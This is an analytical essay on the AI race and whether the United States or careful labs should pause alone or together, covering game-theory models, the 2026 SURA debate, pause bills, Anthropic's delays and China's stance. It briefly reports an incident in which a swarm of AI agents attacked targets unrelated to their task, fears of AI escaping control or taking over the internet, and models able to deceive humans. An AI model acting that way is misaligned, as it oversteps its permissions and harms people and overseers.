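Surprisingly, more information can also increase the risk in the model. For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither knows its own or its rival's capabilities. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. If both know both teams' capabilities, the chance is about 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer knowing one another's capabilities than knowing only their own.

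Enmity in the model measures how strongly a team believes premise 4. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction has an *e* close to 1 and will accept more danger to win. A rival that thinks the same way will too. The belief that losing would be terrible therefore makes continued development more dangerous, whereas premise 4 as usually stated treats that danger as fixed.

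The model assumes a single race in which teams cannot make agreements and only the winner's precautions matter. It is too simple to show how dangerous the actual race is, but it does show that more teams and greater hostility between them can raise the risk even when every team fears a disaster.

### Why a shared danger may not deter anyone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapted this approach to two states deciding whether to pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In their model, the state that develops the technology first causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if it raced, and never if it paused. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they also allow a catastrophe to be far worse than a rival's victory.

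They find four kinds of situation, three of which match the dangerous rows of the table above. In the fourth, which they call Subversion, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the state behind it sees an opportunity and races.

Under their formulas, pausing alone is much harder to justify than joining a rival's pause. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about whether the technology can be built. A state should join a rival's pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. It should pause while the rival races only if a catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. On the earlier scale, where catastrophe is 0 and victory is 100, these thresholds correspond to valuing the rival's lead at about 61 and 90.

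In this model, the state that is ahead is in the better position to pause alone. If it would win an evenly run race 88 per cent of the time, it should pause once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. For the state behind it, the figure is about 16. This runs against the argument, often made by politicians, that America cannot stop because it has a lead to protect. However, the follower has the least reason to join the leader in a pause.

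These results overstate the case for pausing, because a state that pauses in the model can still win. Against an evenly matched racer it wins 18 per cent of the time, which makes the pause more like a slowdown. If a pause meant no chance of winning, the rival's system would carry the same 15 per cent risk whether we raced or not, so we might as well race, however terrible the catastrophe.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues against relying on fear of a shared catastrophe to restrain a race. Tan models a race already under way, in which each player decides when to deploy. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Players therefore deploy even when the expected result is worse than not deploying at all, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". A bigger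 potential catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes more deployments worse than not deploying, without giving any player more reason to wait.

The worked example gives the same result if the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. Even at a 90 per cent risk, if the rival races, racing is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 and pausing is worth 0.10 × 60 = 6.

Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, who found that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. They model the choice before a race has begun, while Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating. For a government deciding today, the difference is whether one fewer racer would lower the danger. It probably would by some amount, since a country with nobody close behind has less reason to hurry, and two projects have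 more chances to go wrong than one. But a high total risk justifies stopping unilaterally only if stopping would reduce that risk.

Some of the harm from AI would fall more heavily on the country that rushes to use it, which gives that country a reason to hold back. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, written in 2023, argued that "Because China" is also a reason to pause, since the first country to rush AI into use is the first to suffer the unemployment, political manipulation and disorder that may follow, and America could lose to China by falling into chaos while China waited. These harms still weigh against racing, because a country can avoid many of them by holding back. Tan's own remedies use the same logic. Making developers privately liable puts more of the cost on whoever deploys, and sharing the prize makes coming second less bad. As Tan recognises, nobody could collect damages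 after an extinction, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand.

### Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the doomsday device

In late 2026, Scott Alexander and the programmer Vitalik Buterin argued publicly about the same question. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* had opposed the demand that careful companies and countries "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever others do. On 28 November Buterin criticised it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), and Alexander replied on X.

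Alexander wrote that he would most like a mutual pause that included governments, and failing that a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining failed, he did not think the better side should surrender. He offered four comparisons:

- He thinks both American parties behave badly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask them to drop out and let the Republicans win.
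- He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or arms makers to stop supplying it.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but he does not want any country to give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but if honest people left it, bad people would dominate the debate there.

He granted that none of these examples was perfect. The Ukrainian and nuclear ones come closest to the interwar analogy, because each concerns a country that would be defenseless against an armed enemy if it gave up its weapons.

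On 3 December, Pace (2026) quoted the passage in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and answered with comparisons in which the weapon also destroys its owner. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons darkens the sky, kills all crops and ends humanity. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to threaten everyone with extinction and seize power from Goodistan. Thirdistan finds out and starts building its own arsenal so it can make the threat first and then disarm Badistan. Pace asks whether Goodistan, after stopping Badistan, should reward Thirdistan or punish it too.

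In another example, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is preparing to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In a third, a social media platform is so addictive that it is killing its users. A competing platform is just as deadly, but its builders plan to fix that once everyone has joined. In the last, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the staff of the company already building one. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

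Pace and Alexander disagree about premise 4, although Pace does not claim that the rival would stop and Alexander does not deny that the technology is dangerous. In Alexander's examples, giving up is the worse outcome. Ukraine's army is not at risk of accidentally killing all Ukrainians, and a nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly if someone uses it. In Pace's examples, joining in is part of the disaster. Pace's examples fit AI better on this point, because a system that nobody can control may do its damage without anyone deciding to attack.

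However, Pace's examples of Mexico and Goodistan make the choice too easy. In both, the choice falls to an authority that has already defeated the worse party and can punish the other. No authority has that power over the United States and China, and Alexander was asking what to do after an attempt at a bargain has failed. The doomsday device is a fairer test because the person choosing is inside one of the competing companies. But the example assumes that the device would be equally deadly whoever built it. If that were true of AI, racing would gain nothing, because every outcome in which anyone raced would be worth 0. But Alexander thinks a careful developer has a real chance of building AI safely.

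Part of the disagreement is moral. Someone may refuse to help build a doomsday device even if refusing does not make the world safer, much as a soldier may refuse an order that others will carry out. No estimate of the risk would change that person's mind. Premise 4 compares outcomes, so it does not address this objection.

### Whether careful developers lower the risk by leading

Defenders of the restraint argument can best reply by accepting that AI could destroy its builder and asking who should build it. If the careful side is more likely to build it safely, the total risk may rise if that side stops.

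Suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time and a careless one 40 per cent of the time. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 40 per cent. If it races and builds the technology first three times out of four, the risk is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5 per cent. Stopping therefore more than doubles the risk. The figures are again only illustrative, but a person can accept the argument without thinking the technology is safe.

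Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026, writing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). Decker, in a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, gives an economic reason. Precautions are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and without a lead they would take more risks.

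Alexander's version, which he calls Plan C, is a fallback if a global pause fails. The careful companies stay as far ahead as they can until AI is about to become really dangerous. They then pause together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies overtake them. Mowshowitz rejects much of the essay but thinks its strongest point is that a global pause probably will not happen and that many of the good outcomes would have to come from something like Plan C.

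*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports the argument that a larger lead lets a developer take more care. In its model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. But this also means that the leader's care falls towards zero as its lead shrinks, however good its intentions.

The main objection to the careful developer's argument is that racing can erode the care that justified it. Suppose competition pushes the careful developer's risk from 10 to 35 per cent and the careless one's from 40 to 50. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 50 = 38.75 per cent, barely lower than the 40 per cent from stopping. If the careful developer's risk reaches 40 per cent, the overall risk is 42.5 per cent, and racing makes everyone less safe.

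Some experimental evidence supports this, but it is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe choices, but neither prediction held.

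In further exploration of the data, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Winners tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers, as one would expect if unsafe development helps players win.

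Both sides of the AI debate can use these results. Plan C looks better if a lead makes people more careful, but a careful company may not stay careful for long if people copy a reckless opponent. The experiment did not test a shared catastrophe, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, and the participants were not running AI companies.

Testimony from inside the companies is more directly relevant. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither was acting responsibly. Hubinger defended Anthropic as trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Even Hubinger's account weakens the claim that careful developers should lead, because that claim depends on their being more likely to succeed, and trying harder may not be enough. Bauschard finds a similar gap in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns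 that AI could escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

Buterin objects that anyone can make the argument. Plan C is more thoughtful in tone than open calls for American dominance, but he thinks that in practice they "amount to basically the exact same thing", because under both, the good side accelerates. A Chinese developer who distrusted American companies could adopt the same plan just as sincerely. If both sides did, each would be racing to protect the world from the other, and neither would have the lead that was supposed to make safety work possible.

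The two plans differ in that Plan C includes a point at which the leaders stop, and its benefits depend on their stopping there. A company that keeps accelerating because a rival is close has not used its lead to improve safety, and under competitive pressure it can always find a rival that looks close.

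## One-sided, conditional and mutual pauses, and how rivals respond

Few of the main American proposals of 2026 would have the United States or its companies stop while China continues, as the charge of unilateral disarmament assumes. The proposals differ in how much one side would do alone and how much would depend on others acting too.

| Proposal (2026) | What one side would do alone | What concerns others |
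|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium, March | The United States stops building and upgrading AI data centres | Countries without similar laws lose access to American AI hardware |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Governments develop the tools to slow AI together |
| Superintelligence ban, September | The United States bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI until it has safety rules | It seeks international agreements on a ban |
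| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic lets in outside evaluators | Democracies agree limits, then approach authoritarian governments |
| Anthropic's own steps, November and December | Anthropic delays its next model and waits before using new ones to build more | Nothing |
| Amodei's statement, 6 December | Nothing | Every leading country pauses, including China |

### Two bills that start at home

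The moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would start and end regardless of what China or any other country did. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers, protected nearby communities and expressly lifted the moratorium.

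The bill would also ban exports of hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, so a government could regain access by passing them. Sen. Sanders's office says this would stop a global race. An export ban can't guarantee that, since China makes some of its own chips, but it does give other governments a reason to pass similar laws. It is also a poorly targeted way to put pressure on a rival, because Britain and Japan would face the same ban until they passed such laws.

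The bill quotes two company leaders in its support. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. Both described a conditional pause, but the bill's moratorium does not include their condition.

Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The department would work with the State Department to seek an international ban. The Associated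 Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The charge of unilateral disarmament applies best to this bill, because American companies would have to stop whether or not China agreed to anything. The bill might even require them to give up systems they already have, because it bans "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the models of 2023 could not deceive people to any significant degree but that the picture today is "totally different".

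Cappelletti notes that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue developing AI. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He said that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for laws over promises, but it does not address what China would do.

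Sanders addressed China by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The precedent supports a mutual agreement better than it supports his bill. Reagan kept American missiles in Europe until the Soviet Union had agreed to give up its own, whereas the bill would pause American development first and leave the agreement for later.

Others in Washington wanted the agreement without the American pause. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but preferred "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Xi to reach a deal that each side could verify and enforce.

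### What companies and their staff have offered

AI companies also warn about the risks of pausing alone. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage, but it warned that a one-sided slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers continued (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

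The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks only for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, and does not ask anyone to stop. This is comparable to training weapons inspectors, which does not disarm a country. The letter's 1,171 signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, adds that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

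In the September essay Amodei explains why he now wants to go slower. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, but these models are also helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face intrusion also alarmed him, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

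Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not by itself slow the company down. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the plan is a slowdown rather than a pause.

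Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably within days to Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. The United States was in a similar position when it proposed naval limits in 1921. A leader gains more than anyone from freezing the order of a race, but it also has more to offer. The United States offered to scrap 15 new ships, which was a much larger sacrifice than letting in evaluators.

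Anthropic's later steps required a larger sacrifice. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage saying that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Six weeks is a long time if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

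The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the delay meant. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training. Another thought a fake pause would soon produce a whistleblower. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders cannot settle this from a blog post, but evaluators inside the company could answer this sort of question.

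Amodei's position on pausing looks inconsistent. In the November essay he called it "both infeasible and undesirable". About a week later he backed a pause, provided it was global and verifiable and included China, as Betz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. One of his reasons in November was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that bound China would remove that concern. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, count against any pause, including a mutual one.

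Amodei also writes in the November essay that Anthropic would stop, even alone, if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Sanders had tried to hold companies to this sort of promise in August. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and cited statements in which each of their companies said it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control. So these companies have accepted that a high enough risk justifies stopping alone, but they disagree with supporters of a unilateral pause about whether the risk is already that high. Nobody can hold a company to such a promise unless it says in advance what evidence would make it stop.

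### Whether one company's restraint changes another's

Amodei built Anthropic on the belief that premise 1, that a rival will not restrain itself no matter what we do, is false for companies. He calls this idea the "Race to the Top". In the November essay, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

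This claim comes from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. It works best for practices that help a company recruit without slowing it down much. Competitors have less reason to copy a delay in training, since they would also lose time. Endorsements are weak evidence either way, because Altman and Musk could praise Amodei's essay without delaying anything.

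Unlike the states of the 1930s, companies also have a government above them that can bind them all. A cautious company can therefore keep developing while it asks for a law that would slow its competitors as much as itself, an option that a cautious state lacked.

Competition law can currently make it hard for AI companies to pause together. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies that all wanted to pause might need the government's permission to do it together.

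The political obstacles are larger. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Companies can also lobby for rules that suit them, so Karpf's question about self-regulation applies even to a law. But if Congress did act, the most reckless and the most careful American companies would both have to stop, and premise 1 would no longer give either a reason to race the other.

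Such a law would solve the problem between American companies, but it would be a unilateral pause by the United States, leaving Chinese developers free to continue. The restraint argument would then depend entirely on China.

### "Stop unilaterally and raise awareness"

Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started the fullest debate about stopping alone. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the essay defines the view it attacks as the belief that safety-minded companies should stop even if they expect others to race on, and that safety-minded employees should quit even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. On this view, a safety-minded country should also ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue. Alexander says people who hold this view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

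Alexander thinks a global pause, his Plan A, will probably not happen, so much depends on Plan C, the fallback in which careful companies use their lead to work on safety. If those companies stop now and their most safety-minded people resign, there will be no lead to use. He thinks stopping alone gives up this fallback to improve the odds of a global pause, and he doubts that it would improve them. His argument does not depend on China being especially wicked.

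Decker supports Alexander and adds an argument about timing. Decker thinks the danger is still years away, so a pause now would waste the safer companies' lead. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse, which seems silly in hindsight, and Decker expects a pause at today's level to look the same. But holding back GPT-2 did little lasting harm. Waiting for the right moment also requires people to recognise it, and Alexander himself has warned that nobody may know when dangerous systems are close.

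Decker also argues that a pause would never end, because nobody can prove that an AI system is not secretly plotting. He compares this with learning an unknown language. A visitor who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past can never be certain that the word means rabbit. But Decker concludes that people communicate anyway and must accept that the problem is "solved enough". By the same reasoning, a pause could end once researchers had met a standard short of proof.

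Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps stopped all capabilities research. It moves the staff who did that work to safety research and products. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

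Irving thinks this conditional pause is easier to start because one company begins it alone. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, without first agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Later it can adjust the definition to fit what others are willing to do.

Britain also tried a unilateral pause after the First World War, when it cancelled three large warships. The Americans did not follow and Britain decided to build again, but it still got naval equality with them in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. This suggests that a side can survive a failed unilateral pause if it notices the failure and can still resume. However, Britain had far longer to notice than an AI company would, because a battleship took years to build.

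Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to a simple one. To keep such an agreement, a company has to judge from unclear evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and Irving thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. His own plan has the same problem, because someone would have to decide that the pause had failed while competitors had a strong incentive to say they were still considering it. A fixed date for resuming would help, but a competitor that knew the date could wait for it.

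Irving and Alexander disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander defines his target as people who have no plan for what happens if the race continues, which excludes a company that would pause and then resume if its rivals kept going. Irving says Alexander concedes this deep in the essay. They still differ over whether a careful company should risk part of its lead to see whether others follow. A company with a lead of several months could probably pause for a few weeks and stay ahead, and if nobody followed, it would at least have evidence for premise 1.

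Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the companies. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should have "a damn good reason" to continue. He disputes the claim that a company ruins the fallback by stopping on its own, and expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help Plan C as well. He also argues that careful companies leave everyone less time when they advance capabilities.

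Alexander and Mowshowitz are partly talking about departures on different scales. If every safety-minded person left the leading companies at once, Plan C would be finished. If a few leave and explain why, the companies lose little and the public learns something. Mowshowitz is mostly considering the effect of one more resignation or warning, so he can be right about that while Alexander is right about a mass departure.

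Vitalik Buterin's objection is moral and draws on Alexander's earlier writing. In the 2010s Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas violence works equally well for both. Buterin thinks racing to build AI is like violence in this respect, because a lead helps a reckless company as much as a careful one. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and he thinks Plan C fails that test.

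His rule is good advice against a rival who sincerely believes it is the careful side. It accounts for the spiral model, in which a Chinese company that read Alexander's essay would see Americans planning to get as far ahead as possible and might speed up. But it would have been disastrous against Hitler. Britain was right to build fighters even though Germany could justify rearmament in much the same words.

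In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to arrange a pause among themselves. But he still rejects stopping alone once bargaining has failed, and his comparisons with Ukraine and nuclear weapons are meant to fit that situation. So it matters whether anyone has seriously tried to bargain with China.

### What China has said and done

The Chinese government dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script. Opponents of a pause could take this as a sign of how China would respond to any American proposal.

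However, China had reasons to object to the plan itself. Under it, democracies would agree on limits among themselves before approaching authoritarian governments. In November Amodei described the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would be accepting limits on AI while the United States kept denying it advanced chips.

Germany objected to unequal limits at Geneva, while Japan accepted them at Washington because it expected to do worse in an open race. China's hostility to an unequal plan is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal one. It might even accept an unequal plan if it came to expect that it would lose the race.

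The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety, which was a central subject of Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, and Amodei applauded these steps in November. But in the week of Xi's visit, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there, according to Roll Call.

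A hotline does not limit anyone's development, and it resembles the crisis channels that the R Street Institute recommended in place of limits. Governments could still use one to test whether a larger agreement is worth pursuing. Reporting an incident reveals little and gives up no lead, so a government that concealed serious incidents would be a poor partner for such an agreement. Prompt reporting would give the other side some reason to pursue one.

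None of this tests premise 1 directly, because the United States has not paused and China has never had to decide whether to follow. According to AsiaOne, Amodei doubts that China would join a global pause. He considers it more realistic that the advanced democracies would hold China back with security measures and export controls, and that China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

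This forecast contradicts premise 1 as its defenders usually state it. Amodei opposes a unilateral pause and wants to keep chips from China, yet he thinks China may restrain itself for its own reasons. He could be wrong, since he is predicting the choices of a secretive government. But someone can share his distrust of China without believing that it will race whatever happens.

The danger of an American pause also depends on what Chinese developers are racing towards. If their aims match Beijing's main AI plan and they mostly want cheap, useful models for the wider economy, a pause would help them win customers. That would hurt American companies, but it would be far less serious than losing a war. But their aims could change once superintelligence looked within reach and the Americans had stopped.

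China's speed also depends partly on American companies. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes Chinese developers have fallen behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that explanation is right, an American pause would slow Chinese progress somewhat because there would be no new American models to learn from, though Chinese developers could still catch up with the existing ones.

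### China and Germany in the 1930s

People who compare a pause with appeasement are usually comparing China with Nazi Germany, whether or not they say so. The two can be compared on their aims, their record of keeping agreements and their fear of the technology.

| | Germany in the 1930s | Hawkish reading of China | Conciliatory reading of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Conquest far beyond its stated grievances | It claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and wants to displace American power | Its main claims are decades old, and its last full-scale war was in 1979 |
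| Agreements | It broke Versailles, and broke the Munich agreement within six months | It rejected the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, and Britain says it broke their treaty on Hong Kong | It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and has stayed in it |
| Fear of the technology | None, since tanks did not threaten the government that built them | It fears what chatbots say, so it censors them and makes them more capable | A party that tolerates no rival power has good reason to fear a system it cannot control |

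The hawks have a serious case about China's aims. Taiwan governs itself, and taking it by force would be an act of conquest, however old China's claim is. But Chinese demands have not grown from one year to the next as Hitler's did in 1938. Rock's warning that not every state with demands has unlimited ambitions applies here, as does Jervis's warning that leaders often cannot tell which kind of state they face.

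Someone could judge China's aims correctly and still not know whether it would keep an agreement on AI. Japan observed the battleship limits while its navy prepared for war with the United States. A Chinese government that wanted Taiwan could likewise keep an AI agreement if it also wanted to avoid losing an AI race or losing control of AI.

Both sides can find support in China's mixed record on agreements. The examples hawks cite concern territory and political control, which the Communist Party considers vital. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires much less of China, because it lets China keep its nuclear weapons. An agreement to pause AI would fall somewhere between these cases, because it would limit something China values but would also limit the United States, which the treaty on Hong Kong did not.

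The biggest difference between the two cases is that a government may fear AI itself. Only his enemies could have given Hitler a reason to stop building bombers. The Chinese government could decide to slow down without trusting Washington if it concluded that its own companies were about to build something the party could not control. Its censorship of chatbots does not show that it has reached this conclusion, because a government can control what a chatbot says about politics and still want it to be as capable as possible.

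An American offer to pause together would have a much better chance than it has now if China came to fear its own systems. Otherwise, an American pause would depend on trusting a government that sees no danger in continuing. The United States could learn more about whether China has that fear from small exchanges, such as the incident hotline or the basic inspections that Khanna wants, than from arguing about whether Xi resembles Hitler. A small exchange that failed would do far less damage than Munich did, because the United States would not have given up anything as valuable as the Czech army.

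## Catching up after a pause and checking that others comply

If the United States paused and China did not, the harm would depend partly on whether the United States could catch up afterwards. Premise 3 is that it could not. Thiessen and Brose base this premise on the claim that better AI builds even better AI.

### What self-improvement does to a lead

If AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a given length can mean a larger gap in capability, though the lead doesn't necessarily get longer. Suppose two countries follow the same path of progress, one six months behind the other. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, the leader becomes eight times as capable, but the follower still reaches each point six months later.

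Such a lead would be permanent only if the leader used those six months to do something the follower could not undo. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line, and that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, disabling it or threatening it into submission. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that a highly intelligent system would still need data and physical experiments to make breakthroughs, and that these take time.

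Arbel and Tokson are less convincing about superintelligence. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but reply that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That may be true, but it addresses premise 4 and does not show that a country that came second could recover.

Their evidence that followers catch up is better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Just knowing that the approach worked helped DeepSeek. OpenAI had itself overtaken Google by using the design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017.

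Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI needs chips from such factories, but its methods spread quickly. A country that lost its lead in methods could probably regain it if it still had the chips.

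### The size of the American lead

The research group Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models took an average of seven months to match the best American ones, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 vary more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied about two months. On a public science test, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent respectively.

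In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at one kind of web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

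A week later the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on hacking. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 flaws in a web browser's code, it never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

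Kimi K3 was therefore close to the best models on popular tests but well behind them on a skill with obvious military uses. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best-supported figure for the American lead is probably four to eight months, and the lead is not secure. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in September (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

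America's lead in computing power is much larger. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this is America's real advantage, because a country with more chips can run more AI even when its models are no better.

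Suppose China has one unit of computing power, America has nine, and China spends half of its unit on research. If one American company matched that research with half a unit, America would have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would fall to 14. Either ratio counts against the idea that a country that loses its lead in AI models will lose a war, although being able to run more AI systems is no use to a country if its army and industry are slow to adopt them.

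### What a pause would cost

If a country that leads by *L* months pauses alone for *P* months while its rival keeps its pace, the lead afterwards is *L* − *P* months. A country seven months ahead would still lead by one month after a six-month pause, but would be five months behind after a year's pause.

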